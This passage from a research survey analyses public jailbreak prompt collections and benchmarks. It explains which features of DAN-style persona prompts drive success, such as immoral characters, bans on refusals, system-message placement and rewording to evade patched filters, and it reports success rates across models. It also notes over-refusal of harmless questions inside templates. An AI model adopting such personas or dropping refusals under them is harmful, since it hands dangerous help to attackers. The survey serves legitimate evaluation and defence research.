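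Both teams had more than one person label the prompts. In the earlier study, three researchers started from eight published patterns, classified the prompts separately and revised the scheme until they agreed on ten patterns. In the later study, three researchers developed the categories and two of them applied them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, of 0.873.

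Despite that agreement, the categories aren't equally informative. Liu and colleagues' tally of attempts implies that 70 of their 78 prompts used character role play, while seven of the ten patterns had three prompts or fewer. Knowing that a prompt uses character role play therefore does little to distinguish it from the others, and comparisons between patterns are unreliable when some have only one or two examples.

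Neither scheme covers prefix injection or refusal suppression well. The text continuation category is close to prefix injection, but there is no category for refusal suppression, even though persona prompts often include it. The researchers sorted whole prompts, so a persona prompt that also banned refusals could easily be categorized by its character alone.

*JailbreakLens* (2024) avoids some of this by classifying sentences instead of whole prompts. Its eight sentence types include those that introduce a scene, describe a character or set a task. This is more useful for finding out what each part of a prompt does, but it takes more work and the labels depend on context. *SoK* (2026), a newer scheme for prompt injection, also splits up the 2023 categories. For example, it divides the pattern that Liu and colleagues call "assumed responsibility" into prompts that move responsibility away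 from the model and prompts that claim the model has a duty to help.

### What the collections miss

Near-duplicates are probably the most serious problem. Yu and colleagues removed exact copies but kept every variant of DAN because they wanted a complete record. Many of those variants differ only in the character's name, so they may be much the same attack. When the researchers changed the names in one highly effective persona prompt, its success rate on misinformation requests fell only a little. But removing either the description of the character as immoral or the rules against refusing cut the rate by almost half.

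Copies are useful for studying how prompts spread, but they distort averages. If 60 of the 100 jailbreaks in a collection were versions of DAN, a filter that recognised only DAN would block 60% of the collection but no other method.

The collections also focus on ChatGPT. On one website in Shen and colleagues' study, users had to name the model each prompt was for, and 93% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers searched mostly English-language sites for English labels, so they would have missed communities that used other languages or had their own words for jailbreaking.

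User labels and votes cause other problems. A user may call a prompt a jailbreak because it worked once, because they hope it will work, or because the label attracts readers. Yu and colleagues dropped prompts with negative votes, which probably removed many failures but also made their collection less representative of what people try.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined 2.2 million logged conversations, some from hacking events and a site where people shared unusual chats. When the researchers read a sample from these sources, they found that most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts. People often asked general questions or tested what the model could do. The study then identified jailbreaks automatically by whether the messages were toxic. This is a poor substitute for human labels because a user can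 ask for dangerous instructions politely.

### The archives in 2025 and 2026

Jailbreaking communities kept growing long after Jailbreak Chat became inactive. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the forum had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, and that X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

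It isn't clear exactly why Reddit banned the forum. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a request on the forum for an altered image of a real woman. Reddit removed the request after a reporter asked about it, but banned the forum under its rule against breaking the site, not its rule on intimate images.

The ban removed a large public archive without ending the activity. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* quotes a researcher who says jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now has a division of labour, with people using different platforms to find methods, develop them and sell the results. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that early shared prompts often didn't work and that users have begun to move beyond fixed prompts.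 Both accounts rely on companies that monitor online threats and have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but according to both, a list of copied prompts now captures less of what attackers do.

Newer datasets are much larger, mostly because they merge older ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, combined 48 sources into a set of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, along with more than a million harmless prompts. It uses "jailbreak" more broadly than Shen and colleagues do, including undisguised harmful requests, so its total isn't comparable with their 1,405. A separate column marks whether each prompt uses an evasion tactic, so researchers can remove the plain requests.

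*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticises several earlier datasets for not recording which tactics their prompts use. Without this information, a researcher can't easily tell whether a set of 100,000 prompts contains hundreds of methods or repeats the same few.

### Should researchers publish the prompts?

Shen and colleagues released all 1,405 jailbreaks in an anonymised dataset. Wei and colleagues withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks and described in general terms how they built them.

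The case for publishing is that developers and outside researchers need to know what they are defending against. Shen and colleagues accept that people might misuse their data but think awareness matters more. They also reported their findings privately to four model developers and a prompt-sharing site, but only one of the five had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. Publication reaches developers who ignore private warnings and researchers nobody thought to warn. It also lets others repeat the experiments, which they can't do properly without the prompts.

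Publishing these prompts raises less concern about misuse when attackers could already find them, as with a popular Reddit post. Releasing the Discord prompts that users had tried to keep out of public view made them easier for other attackers to copy, although it also exposed them to the developers whom those users were trying to avoid.

In a user study, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to write jailbreaks and found that even inexperienced participants could succeed, so withholding prompts won't stop everyone who wants a jailbreak. It may still stop people who wouldn't bother to write their own, and a template lets many people reuse one person's work for very different requests.

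Publication is also less useful if nobody fixes the problem. One of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for over 240 days, so being public evidently didn't guarantee a quick fix. A company that runs its own model can fix a weakness before researchers release the details. This works less well for open-weight models, because people can keep using copies they downloaded before the fix.

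The two choices may be consistent. Shen and colleagues mainly republished prompts that other people had already shared, while Wei and colleagues withheld attacks of their own. A researcher could reasonably publish old prompts that are already widely available, since researchers gain a lot and attackers gain little, and hold back new ones until developers have had time to respond.

Some recent research uses prompts that reached developers or governments privately. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had submitted attacks to Anthropic's bounty programme or worked with government institutes in the UK and US. Nineteen used ciphers and only some of the other nine used role play, so a public archive dominated by DAN variants would have represented that set poorly.

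## How are collected prompts made into a test, and what does a score mean?

A collected prompt becomes a test only when researchers put questions into it, run a model on the result and judge the replies. Their choices at each step can change the score a great deal, even if the prompts and the model stay the same.

### Building a test from 55 prompts

Shen and colleagues turned their collection into one of the largest tests of this kind. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups of similar prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to the rest of the group, and two at random. This gave them 55 templates.

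They based the questions on OpenAI's usage policy, which listed what customers may not do with its models. They chose 13 scenarios, including malware, fraud, hate speech, political lobbying and legal opinions, and left out child sexual abuse. For each scenario, they told GPT-4 to write 30 questions that it could not answer under the policy, then checked by hand that the questions were relevant.

They put every question into every template and sent each combination five times. A chat model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it on the next try. The full set has

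$$13 \text{ scenarios} \times 30 \text{ questions} \times 5 \text{ repeats} \times 11 \text{ groups} \times 5 \text{ prompts} = 107{,}250$$

samples, and the researchers tested six models.

A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, an attempt failed if the question was how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what a botnet is. As a control, the researchers also asked all the questions without a jailbreak.

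On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5% with a jailbreak and 41.0% without one. The most effective prompts came close to 100%.

The size of the test makes these numbers look more precise than they are. All 107,250 samples come from 390 questions and 55 templates, and five replies to the same prompt tend to agree. If $n$ replies come in clusters of $m$, and replies within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

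$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. For one template and one scenario, $n$ is 150 and $m$ is 5. With an invented correlation of 0.8, those 150 replies would be worth about 36. The five prompts from each group also resemble one another, so the 55 templates probably amount to fewer than 55 separate attacks. Taking the same number from each group does at least stop the biggest one from dominating the average.

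The researchers also ran 129 prompts from outside the 11 groups on GPT-3.5. These had an average success rate of 64.4%, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The popular prompts therefore weren't much stronger than the obscure ones.

### Questions that needed no jailbreak

A control rate of 41.0% means that GPT-3.5 was already answering many of the "forbidden" questions. The rate varied enormously between scenarios.

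| Scenario | Bare questions | Average with a jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |

In six of the 13 scenarios, GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised the average answer rate in those six from about 9% to 60%. In the other seven, they raised it only from 69% to 76%.

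For political lobbying, the model answered the bare questions in 145 of 150 tries. One question was a request for campaign emails aimed at different demographic groups. OpenAI's policy forbade this use, but the model evidently hadn't learned to refuse it, so no jailbreak was needed. Some jailbreak prompts even kept the model from answering. With one, the model stayed in character and declined to write the emails because they had nothing to do with the character's purpose.

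A fairer measure is the share of refusals that the jailbreaks removed. If the success rate is $b$ for bare questions and $a$ with a jailbreak, and if jailbreaks never spoil an answer that the model would have given anyway, that share is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.685-0.410}{1-0.410} \approx 0.47$$

The lobbying results show that jailbreaks sometimes spoil an answer, so 47% is probably a slight underestimate, but it is still well below the headline figure of 68.5%.

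### StrongREJECT's questions and formula

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to improve both the questions and the grading.

They found faults in several existing question sets. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so one subject accounts for about 5% of the score. Shen and colleagues' set includes a question asking whether the user's symptoms mean cancer, but lists none. Another set asks about cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 readily discusses.

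StrongREJECT has 313 questions in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The researchers wrote about 70% of the questions for the benchmark and took about 10% each from AdvBench and from Shen and colleagues. They kept a question only if recent models from the major developers refused it and people could check the answer.

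The benchmark also includes only prompts that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's replies would reveal little. This makes it safer to share, but the benchmark can't show whether a jailbreak gives people knowledge they would struggle to find elsewhere.

The grader is another language model, GPT-4o-mini in most of the paper. It reads the question and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

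$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model doesn't refuse, but its answer gets only 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The ratings become 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is

$$(1-0) \times \frac{0.25+0.5}{2} = 0.375$$

A grader that only recorded whether the model had refused would give this reply full marks.

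Researchers usually report the average over all questions, which hides some of this detail. An average of 0.375 could mean mediocre answers to everything, or perfect answers to three questions in eight and refusals to the rest. Someone planning misuse would find the second much more useful.

The formula has no separate term for accuracy, so a confident, detailed answer that is wrong may score well if the grading model doesn't detect the error.

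### How well graders agree with people

Souly and colleagues hired five people through a labelling company to grade model replies, so that they could compare automatic graders with human judgement. The replies came from applying 17 jailbreak methods, some of them from Jailbreak Chat, to 60 of the StrongREJECT questions. Few of these methods worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2, so to get enough harmful answers they added Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral whose makers had trained it not to refuse.

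The five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the median rating to a 0-to-1 scale. They then scored the 1,361 rated replies with nine automatic graders. The table gives results for six of them.

| Grader | Average bias | Average error | Average error on harmful replies | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
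| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o-mini | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

Bias is the grader's score minus the human score, so a positive figure means the grader rated the jailbreaks as more successful than people did. Error measures the difference regardless of direction, and the second error column covers only replies that people rated as at least partly harmful. The last column compares how people and graders ranked the jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a value of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

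Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it finds none. Its bias is +0.484, almost half the scale. The published averages imply that people rated about three-quarters of the replies as completely harmless, and that keyword matching counted roughly 65% of these harmless replies as successes.

Keyword matching was no better at ranking the methods. The correlation was −0.394, which could easily be chance with only 17 methods, but it shows no agreement between the rankings. A researcher who relied on keywords could have picked the wrong jailbreak as the most effective.

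OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite mistake and missed most of the harm. Its average error looks acceptable only because so many of the replies were harmless.

HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, grades replies with a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to classify them. This grader did nearly as well as StrongREJECT on most measures, so the results support careful grading in general more than StrongREJECT in particular. About 11,000 of the 15,000 replies used to train the small StrongREJECT grader also came from HarmBench.

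### Repeated tries

Someone using a jailbreak can usually try again after a refusal. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a prompt has a 10% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in five tries is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. A paper that reports 10% and one that reports 41% could therefore be describing the same prompt and the same model.

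The formula gives too high an answer when some questions are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half the questions have a 20% chance per try and the other half never succeed. The average is still 10%, but the share answered at least once in five tries is only

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.8^5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0) \approx 34\%$$

If a model always answered one question in ten and never answered the rest, further tries would not get any more questions answered. Researchers who want the success rate for five tries should count the questions answered at least once in five, because they can't calculate it reliably from the average success rate per try.

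Shen and colleagues sent each prompt five times but averaged over all the replies, so their 68.5% is a rate per try.

Trying several different jailbreaks can raise the rate further. Souly and colleagues ran 37 methods on all 313 questions. On GPT-4o, the best single method had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74, and only six methods averaged above 0.30. When the researchers took each question's highest score across all methods, the average rose to 0.95. GPT-4o resisted most of the jailbreaks fairly well, but an attacker who tried them all could still get a good answer to almost every question.

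Taking the best of 37 replies after a grader has marked them all also assumes that that attacker can tell which reply to trust. This may be difficult for someone who doesn't already know the answer.

### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, GPT-4's replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but also make it less capable.

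A low score on a forbidden question doesn't show whether the model was unable to give a good answer or was holding back. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which the model had little reason to refuse. In the first, they applied the 37 jailbreak methods to the 313 forbidden questions and sent them to Dolphin. In the second, they applied the same methods to 171 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that ordinary models refused least often tended to produce the worst answers.

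Part of that pattern may come from measuring refusals by keyword matching, which their own comparison had found to be badly biased. A method that makes a model write nonsense will produce few refusal phrases, so it will seem good at avoiding refusals and bad at getting answers. The lower MMLU scores don't depend on keywords, so they are better evidence that some jailbreaks reduce ability.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem using questions whose answers are easy to check, such as school mathematics problems, because few people can judge a set of bomb instructions. The researchers used a system message or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, and then jailbroke them.

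For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, and the model refused most of them. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that the model could still solve problems with strange but harmless subjects.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

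$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model didn't refuse. If a model normally gets 90% right but only 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request until it works, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. An attack's success rate did not clearly predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers to over 99% of the questions, but accuracy on this test fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack.

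None of the eight attacks was a persona prompt from a public collection, so the results are harder to apply to DAN. An attack that rewrites a problem can damage it, although the researchers tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model to change only the context. A persona template adds text around the question without changing it, so there is less reason to expect a large loss.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was no smaller for larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a conflicting result. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning.

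Ciphers probably explain some of the disagreement. Most of the jailbreaks use them, and the weaker Claude models couldn't decode some, so a more capable model would lose less accuracy on these. Role play and the other methods that don't use ciphers noticeably reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but the loss was generally under 10% for Sonnet 4 and above.

The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. The best result is a reasonable estimate of what a determined attacker could get, though a casual user would probably do worse.

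Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly need recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals had to carry out a longer task itself, and a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

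All the models were Anthropic's, and the main tests used harmless multiple-choice questions, so the 7.7% figure may not apply to requests for detailed instructions. Even so, it is unwise to assume that a capable model's jailbroken answers are poor.

### Benchmarks that compare models

Individual papers choose their own questions, templates and graders, which makes their success rates hard to compare. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has tried to standardise the process. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark first measures a system's safety without any attack, then applies widely shared jailbreaks and measures it again. The difference is the "Resilience Gap":

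$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{ordinary safety score} - \text{safety score under attack}$$

For text, the ordinary test uses 1,200 public prompts in twelve risk categories. MLCommons grades the ordinary and jailbreak tests with the same rubric, so its benchmark includes the control that Shen and colleagues had to report separately.

MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than they did normally. But its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the systems behind the text results, so customers can't use those results to choose a product.

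The gap can also be misleading on its own. For example, if one model falls from 99% safe to 90% under attack and another from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap but gives more than three times as many unsafe replies under attack. On the lobbying questions, GPT-3.5 would have had a negative gap, because the jailbreaks made it answer less often.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its test of four leading models under identical conditions, which estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

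A test can account for repeated tries by reporting the expected cost of one success. If each independent try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, that cost is $c/p$. A prompt that works 1% of the time at five cents a try costs an average of $5 per success. Many attackers can easily afford that, so a 1% success rate gives little protection against them.

### Old prompts and leaked tests

Developers can read public collections too, so a test built from them may stop measuring what researchers want it to measure.

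Shen and colleagues repeated their test on later versions of GPT-3.5. In June 2023 the jailbreaks succeeded 67.1% of the time, almost as often as in March. In November the rate was 10.3%, yet GPT-3.5 still answered about 41% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak.

The researchers then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into prompts that had stopped working. GPT-3.5 refused to answer those too. Apparently the model, or a filter around it, was reacting mainly to the template rather than the question. Small changes to the prompts' wording restored much of their effect, and the highest success rate for any prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

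A fixed set of templates can therefore show a large improvement in safety even when the system has mostly become better at recognising those templates. It can also hide new over-refusals, such as refusing to add 1 and 1. OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed, so the result doesn't prove that it trained on the collected prompts, but such training could produce this result.

Templates can also end up in training data by accident. Models learn from web pages, and the best-known persona prompts have been on the web since 2023, often alongside the replies they produced. The effect on a test is unclear, because a model might learn to refuse such prompts or might learn from old transcripts how DAN is meant to reply.

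Templates can stay in use long after their source becomes inactive. Assogba and colleagues' 2026 paper tests a defence on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with six fixed templates, four of them from Jailbreak Chat, which had long been inactive. Two of the four are developer-mode prompts and the other two assign the model an unscrupulous character.

The defence adjusts the narrow features into which a sparse autoencoder, a type of network, splits a model's activations. The researchers ran the same harmful request with and without a template and compared the features on the words of the request itself:

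$$d = \text{mean}(z \mid \text{request alone}) - \text{mean}(z \mid \text{same words inside the template})$$

Here $z$ is the list of features. A statistical test picked out the features that shifted consistently across many requests. While the model writes, the defence pushes those features back by the average shift $\Delta$:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The defence then converts $z'$ back into ordinary activations and adds back the information the autoencoder lost.

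The researchers combined the StrongREJECT questions with AdvBench to get 808 different requests. They used half for training and half for testing, but five of the templates appeared in both halves. Good results on those five show that the defence can handle new requests inside familiar templates, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar jailbreak.

The researchers tested for that by holding out the sixth template and six methods that rewrite the request, and by running PAIR, which adapts to each model. On the held-out attacks, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better than two methods that adjust the ordinary activations. It also beat the stronger of those two under PAIR. These results are more informative because they don't depend on recognising a template from 2023.

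Assogba and colleagues included only attacks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on one or more of their models, so the old Jailbreak Chat templates in their test still worked on some open models from 2024. This selection keeps prompts that no longer work out of the test, but it also makes the average success rate a poor guide to collected prompts in general.

The study also shows why a safety score needs a test of usefulness alongside it. Its safety score is 1 minus the average StrongREJECT score, so a model that writes gibberish counts as perfectly safe. The researchers also ran an older defence, Circuit Breakers, for comparison. It reduced the fluency of three of the four models almost to zero, which would have looked like protection on the safety score alone.

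Question sets also become outdated. Souly and colleagues warn that developers change their rules, noting that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses. A model that answers a question its developer now permits would still lose marks on an old benchmark.

Keeping a test private reduces the risk of leakage but makes the results harder to check. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes each of its 28 jailbreaks briefly and leaves out the full templates to avoid helping attackers. Leaving them out also makes developers less likely to train on the templates by accident.

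## Why does the same prompt work on one model and fail on another?

AIM, a persona template from Jailbreak Chat, instructs the model to play an immoral character and put a label before its answers. When Wei and colleagues tried it with their 32 curated requests in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97%, GPT-4 to 75% and Claude v1.3 to none. Results for the other persona prompts they tested varied almost as much between models.

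| Persona prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode with added prefix injection | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant in the system message | 88% | 53% | not run |

The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its table lists 9% (three of 32 requests) for a developer-mode prompt with added prefix injection, so Claude's resistance to role play wasn't complete. The ordinary developer-mode prompt had no successes, but a difference of three could easily be chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.24), so the results don't show that adding prefix injection helped.

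AIM's failure on Claude is much better established. On the 317 held-out requests, AIM succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, which puts its true success rate on Claude below about 1% for similar requests.

Evil Confidant had the highest "JB score" on Jailbreak Chat when the researchers chose their prompts, yet GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when the prompt was in the user's turn. When the same instructions were in the system message, GPT-4 answered 17 of them, so it was evidently able to adopt the persona. A persona prompt that fails in a chat window may therefore still work through an interface that lets users write the system message.

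### Signs of training against role play

Wei and colleagues cite two Anthropic documents as evidence that the company had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The other results count against the simpler explanation that Claude was more cautious about everything. When the prompt buried the request among unrelated tasks, Claude answered 47% of the requests and GPT-4 answered 44%. When the prompt disguised sensitive words that GPT-4 had picked out, Claude answered 59% and GPT-4 answered 34%.

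The researchers also put one harmless question, about unicorns, into every prompt. Claude failed to answer it under AIM and Evil Confidant, but both OpenAI models answered it under all the persona prompts. Since the question was harmless, Claude was probably reacting to the persona.

The paper's text describes Claude as refusing the harmless question under the role-play attacks generally, but its table records a correct answer under both developer-mode prompts. With the ordinary developer-mode prompt, Claude answered the harmless question and refused all 32 harmful ones, as a developer would want. However, a single harmless question can't show how Claude would have treated others.

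Training against role play can't fully explain the difference between the two companies' models. Claude also refused every request presented as the topic of an encyclopedia article, which involves no persona, while GPT-4 answered 38% of them.

### Prompts that only some models can follow

The order of the models reverses for prompts that combine several simple methods. The combination that worked best on GPT-4 got harmful answers to 94% of the curated requests on that model, 81% on Claude and 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another combination got 69% on GPT-4, 84% on Claude and 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude refused none of the requests under this second combination, though it had refused all of them under AIM. The remaining 16% of its replies were unclear.

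GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't refuse these prompts either. Between 97% and 100% of its replies to the three combinations were unclear, and it couldn't answer the unicorn question inside any of them. Part of each prompt was in an encoding it mostly couldn't read.

It helps to split a jailbreak's success rate into three parts:

$$p(\text{success}) = p(\text{follows}) \times p(\text{answers} \mid \text{follows}) \times p(\text{passes filters} \mid \text{answers})$$

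Safety training is meant to lower the middle term. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well against combined prompts because its first term was close to zero, so we can't judge its safety training from that score. A developer who replaced such a model with a more capable one would lose that protection even if the safety training stayed the same.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* argues that better safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks, which would make the first term matter more. Persona prompts mostly avoid the issue because they are in plain English, and any model that can hold a conversation can follow them.

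Longer prompts do not necessarily work better. Among the 55 templates that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5, the correlation between length and success was 0.156, too weak to distinguish from chance.

### The same templates on six models

Shen and colleagues ran their prompts on five models besides GPT-3.5. Users had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, so the test also measures how well they work on other developers' models.

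| Model | Developer | Bare questions | Average template | Best template |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | ZhipuAI | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | Databricks | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

Dolly's developers had not trained it to refuse, and it answered most of the questions without a jailbreak. Dolly's jailbreak success rate is the highest in the table, but the templates added only about one percentage point because there were few refusals to remove.

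PaLM 2 looks resistant for a different reason. The templates raised its answer rate on some topics and lowered it on others, so the changes nearly cancel in the average. The rate rose from 12.7% to 49.3% on questions about illegal activity, but fell from 69.3% to 44.6% on pornography and from 91.3% to 66.2% on legal opinions.

For questions about illegal activity alone, which most of the models had learned to refuse, the differences between the models largely disappear. With a jailbreak template, the answer rates were 51.7% for GPT-3.5, 54.4% for GPT-4, 49.3% for PaLM 2, 46.8% for ChatGLM and 52.6% for Vicuna. These five models came from four developers and varied greatly in size.

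Vicuna matched GPT-3.5 particularly closely, answering 6.7% of the bare questions against GPT-3.5's 5.3%. Vicuna was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Shen and colleagues attribute its refusals to fine-tuning on text from a model that was. It may have learned the weaknesses of that model's refusals too, which would help explain why prompts written for ChatGPT worked so well on it.

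None of the six was an Anthropic model. Together with the results for Claude v1.3, the table suggests that in 2023 a prompt's success depended less on the model's developer or size than on whether the developer had trained it specifically against role play. This conclusion is tentative because only one model was resistant.

### One product over eight months

A developer can also change how a prompt works by updating a model under the same name. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using the 55 templates from the largest groups and 129 prompts from smaller ones.

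| GPT-3.5 version | Bare questions | Popular templates, average | Popular templates, best | Other prompts, average | Other prompts, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November version answered roughly 42% of the bare questions but only 10% of the same questions in a template, so adding a template now led to fewer answers. If the model had learned to recognize the question behind the template, it would have answered both at about the same rate.

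GPT-3.5's refusals to add 1 and 1 inside these templates fit this. So does the failure of Claude, another company's model, to name the unicorn under AIM half a year earlier.

Small rewordings raised the popular templates' average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of rewording. A reworded persona prompt still describes the same character with the same rules, so the November safeguard seems to have depended partly on the exact text. But the reworded prompts were still well below the 68.5% that the originals achieved in March. Either the safeguard also detected more general features of the prompts, or the rewording made some of them less effective.

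The less popular prompts lost almost as much effectiveness on average as the famous ones, so OpenAI probably didn't just block a list of famous prompts. However, three of the 129 still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Persona prompts on current models

DAN-style templates now rarely work on at least two of Anthropic's recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each put into six fixed forms, including a DAN-style role play, encodings and an encyclopedia article. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the reply as harmful.

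Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, or 0.17% and 0.04%. These figures pool all six forms and don't give a separate rate for the persona template. They do set a ceiling on it. Each form accounts for 7,826 attempts, so even if every success had come from the DAN-style prompt, its rate would be

$$\frac{80}{7826} \approx 1.0\% \text{ on Opus 4.8} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{17}{7826} \approx 0.2\% \text{ on Fable 5}$$

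This is strong evidence about one template on two models, but it does little to show progress since 2023. AIM already failed on Claude v1.3, so Anthropic may have had little room to improve. The judging was also strict. One of the five judges rated only 20% of the disputed replies as harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% as harmful.

Newly written framings succeed more often than fixed ones. In another of Franco's tests, an attacking model rewrote each request once, using techniques such as role play, appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. The rewritten requests succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the later Fable 5.1, which Franco did not test with the fixed templates. These rates combine all the framings, so the share due to personas is unknown.

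Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to persuade. Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two, which may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same attacker gained much less in a test where it refined its prompts after each refusal. That method succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

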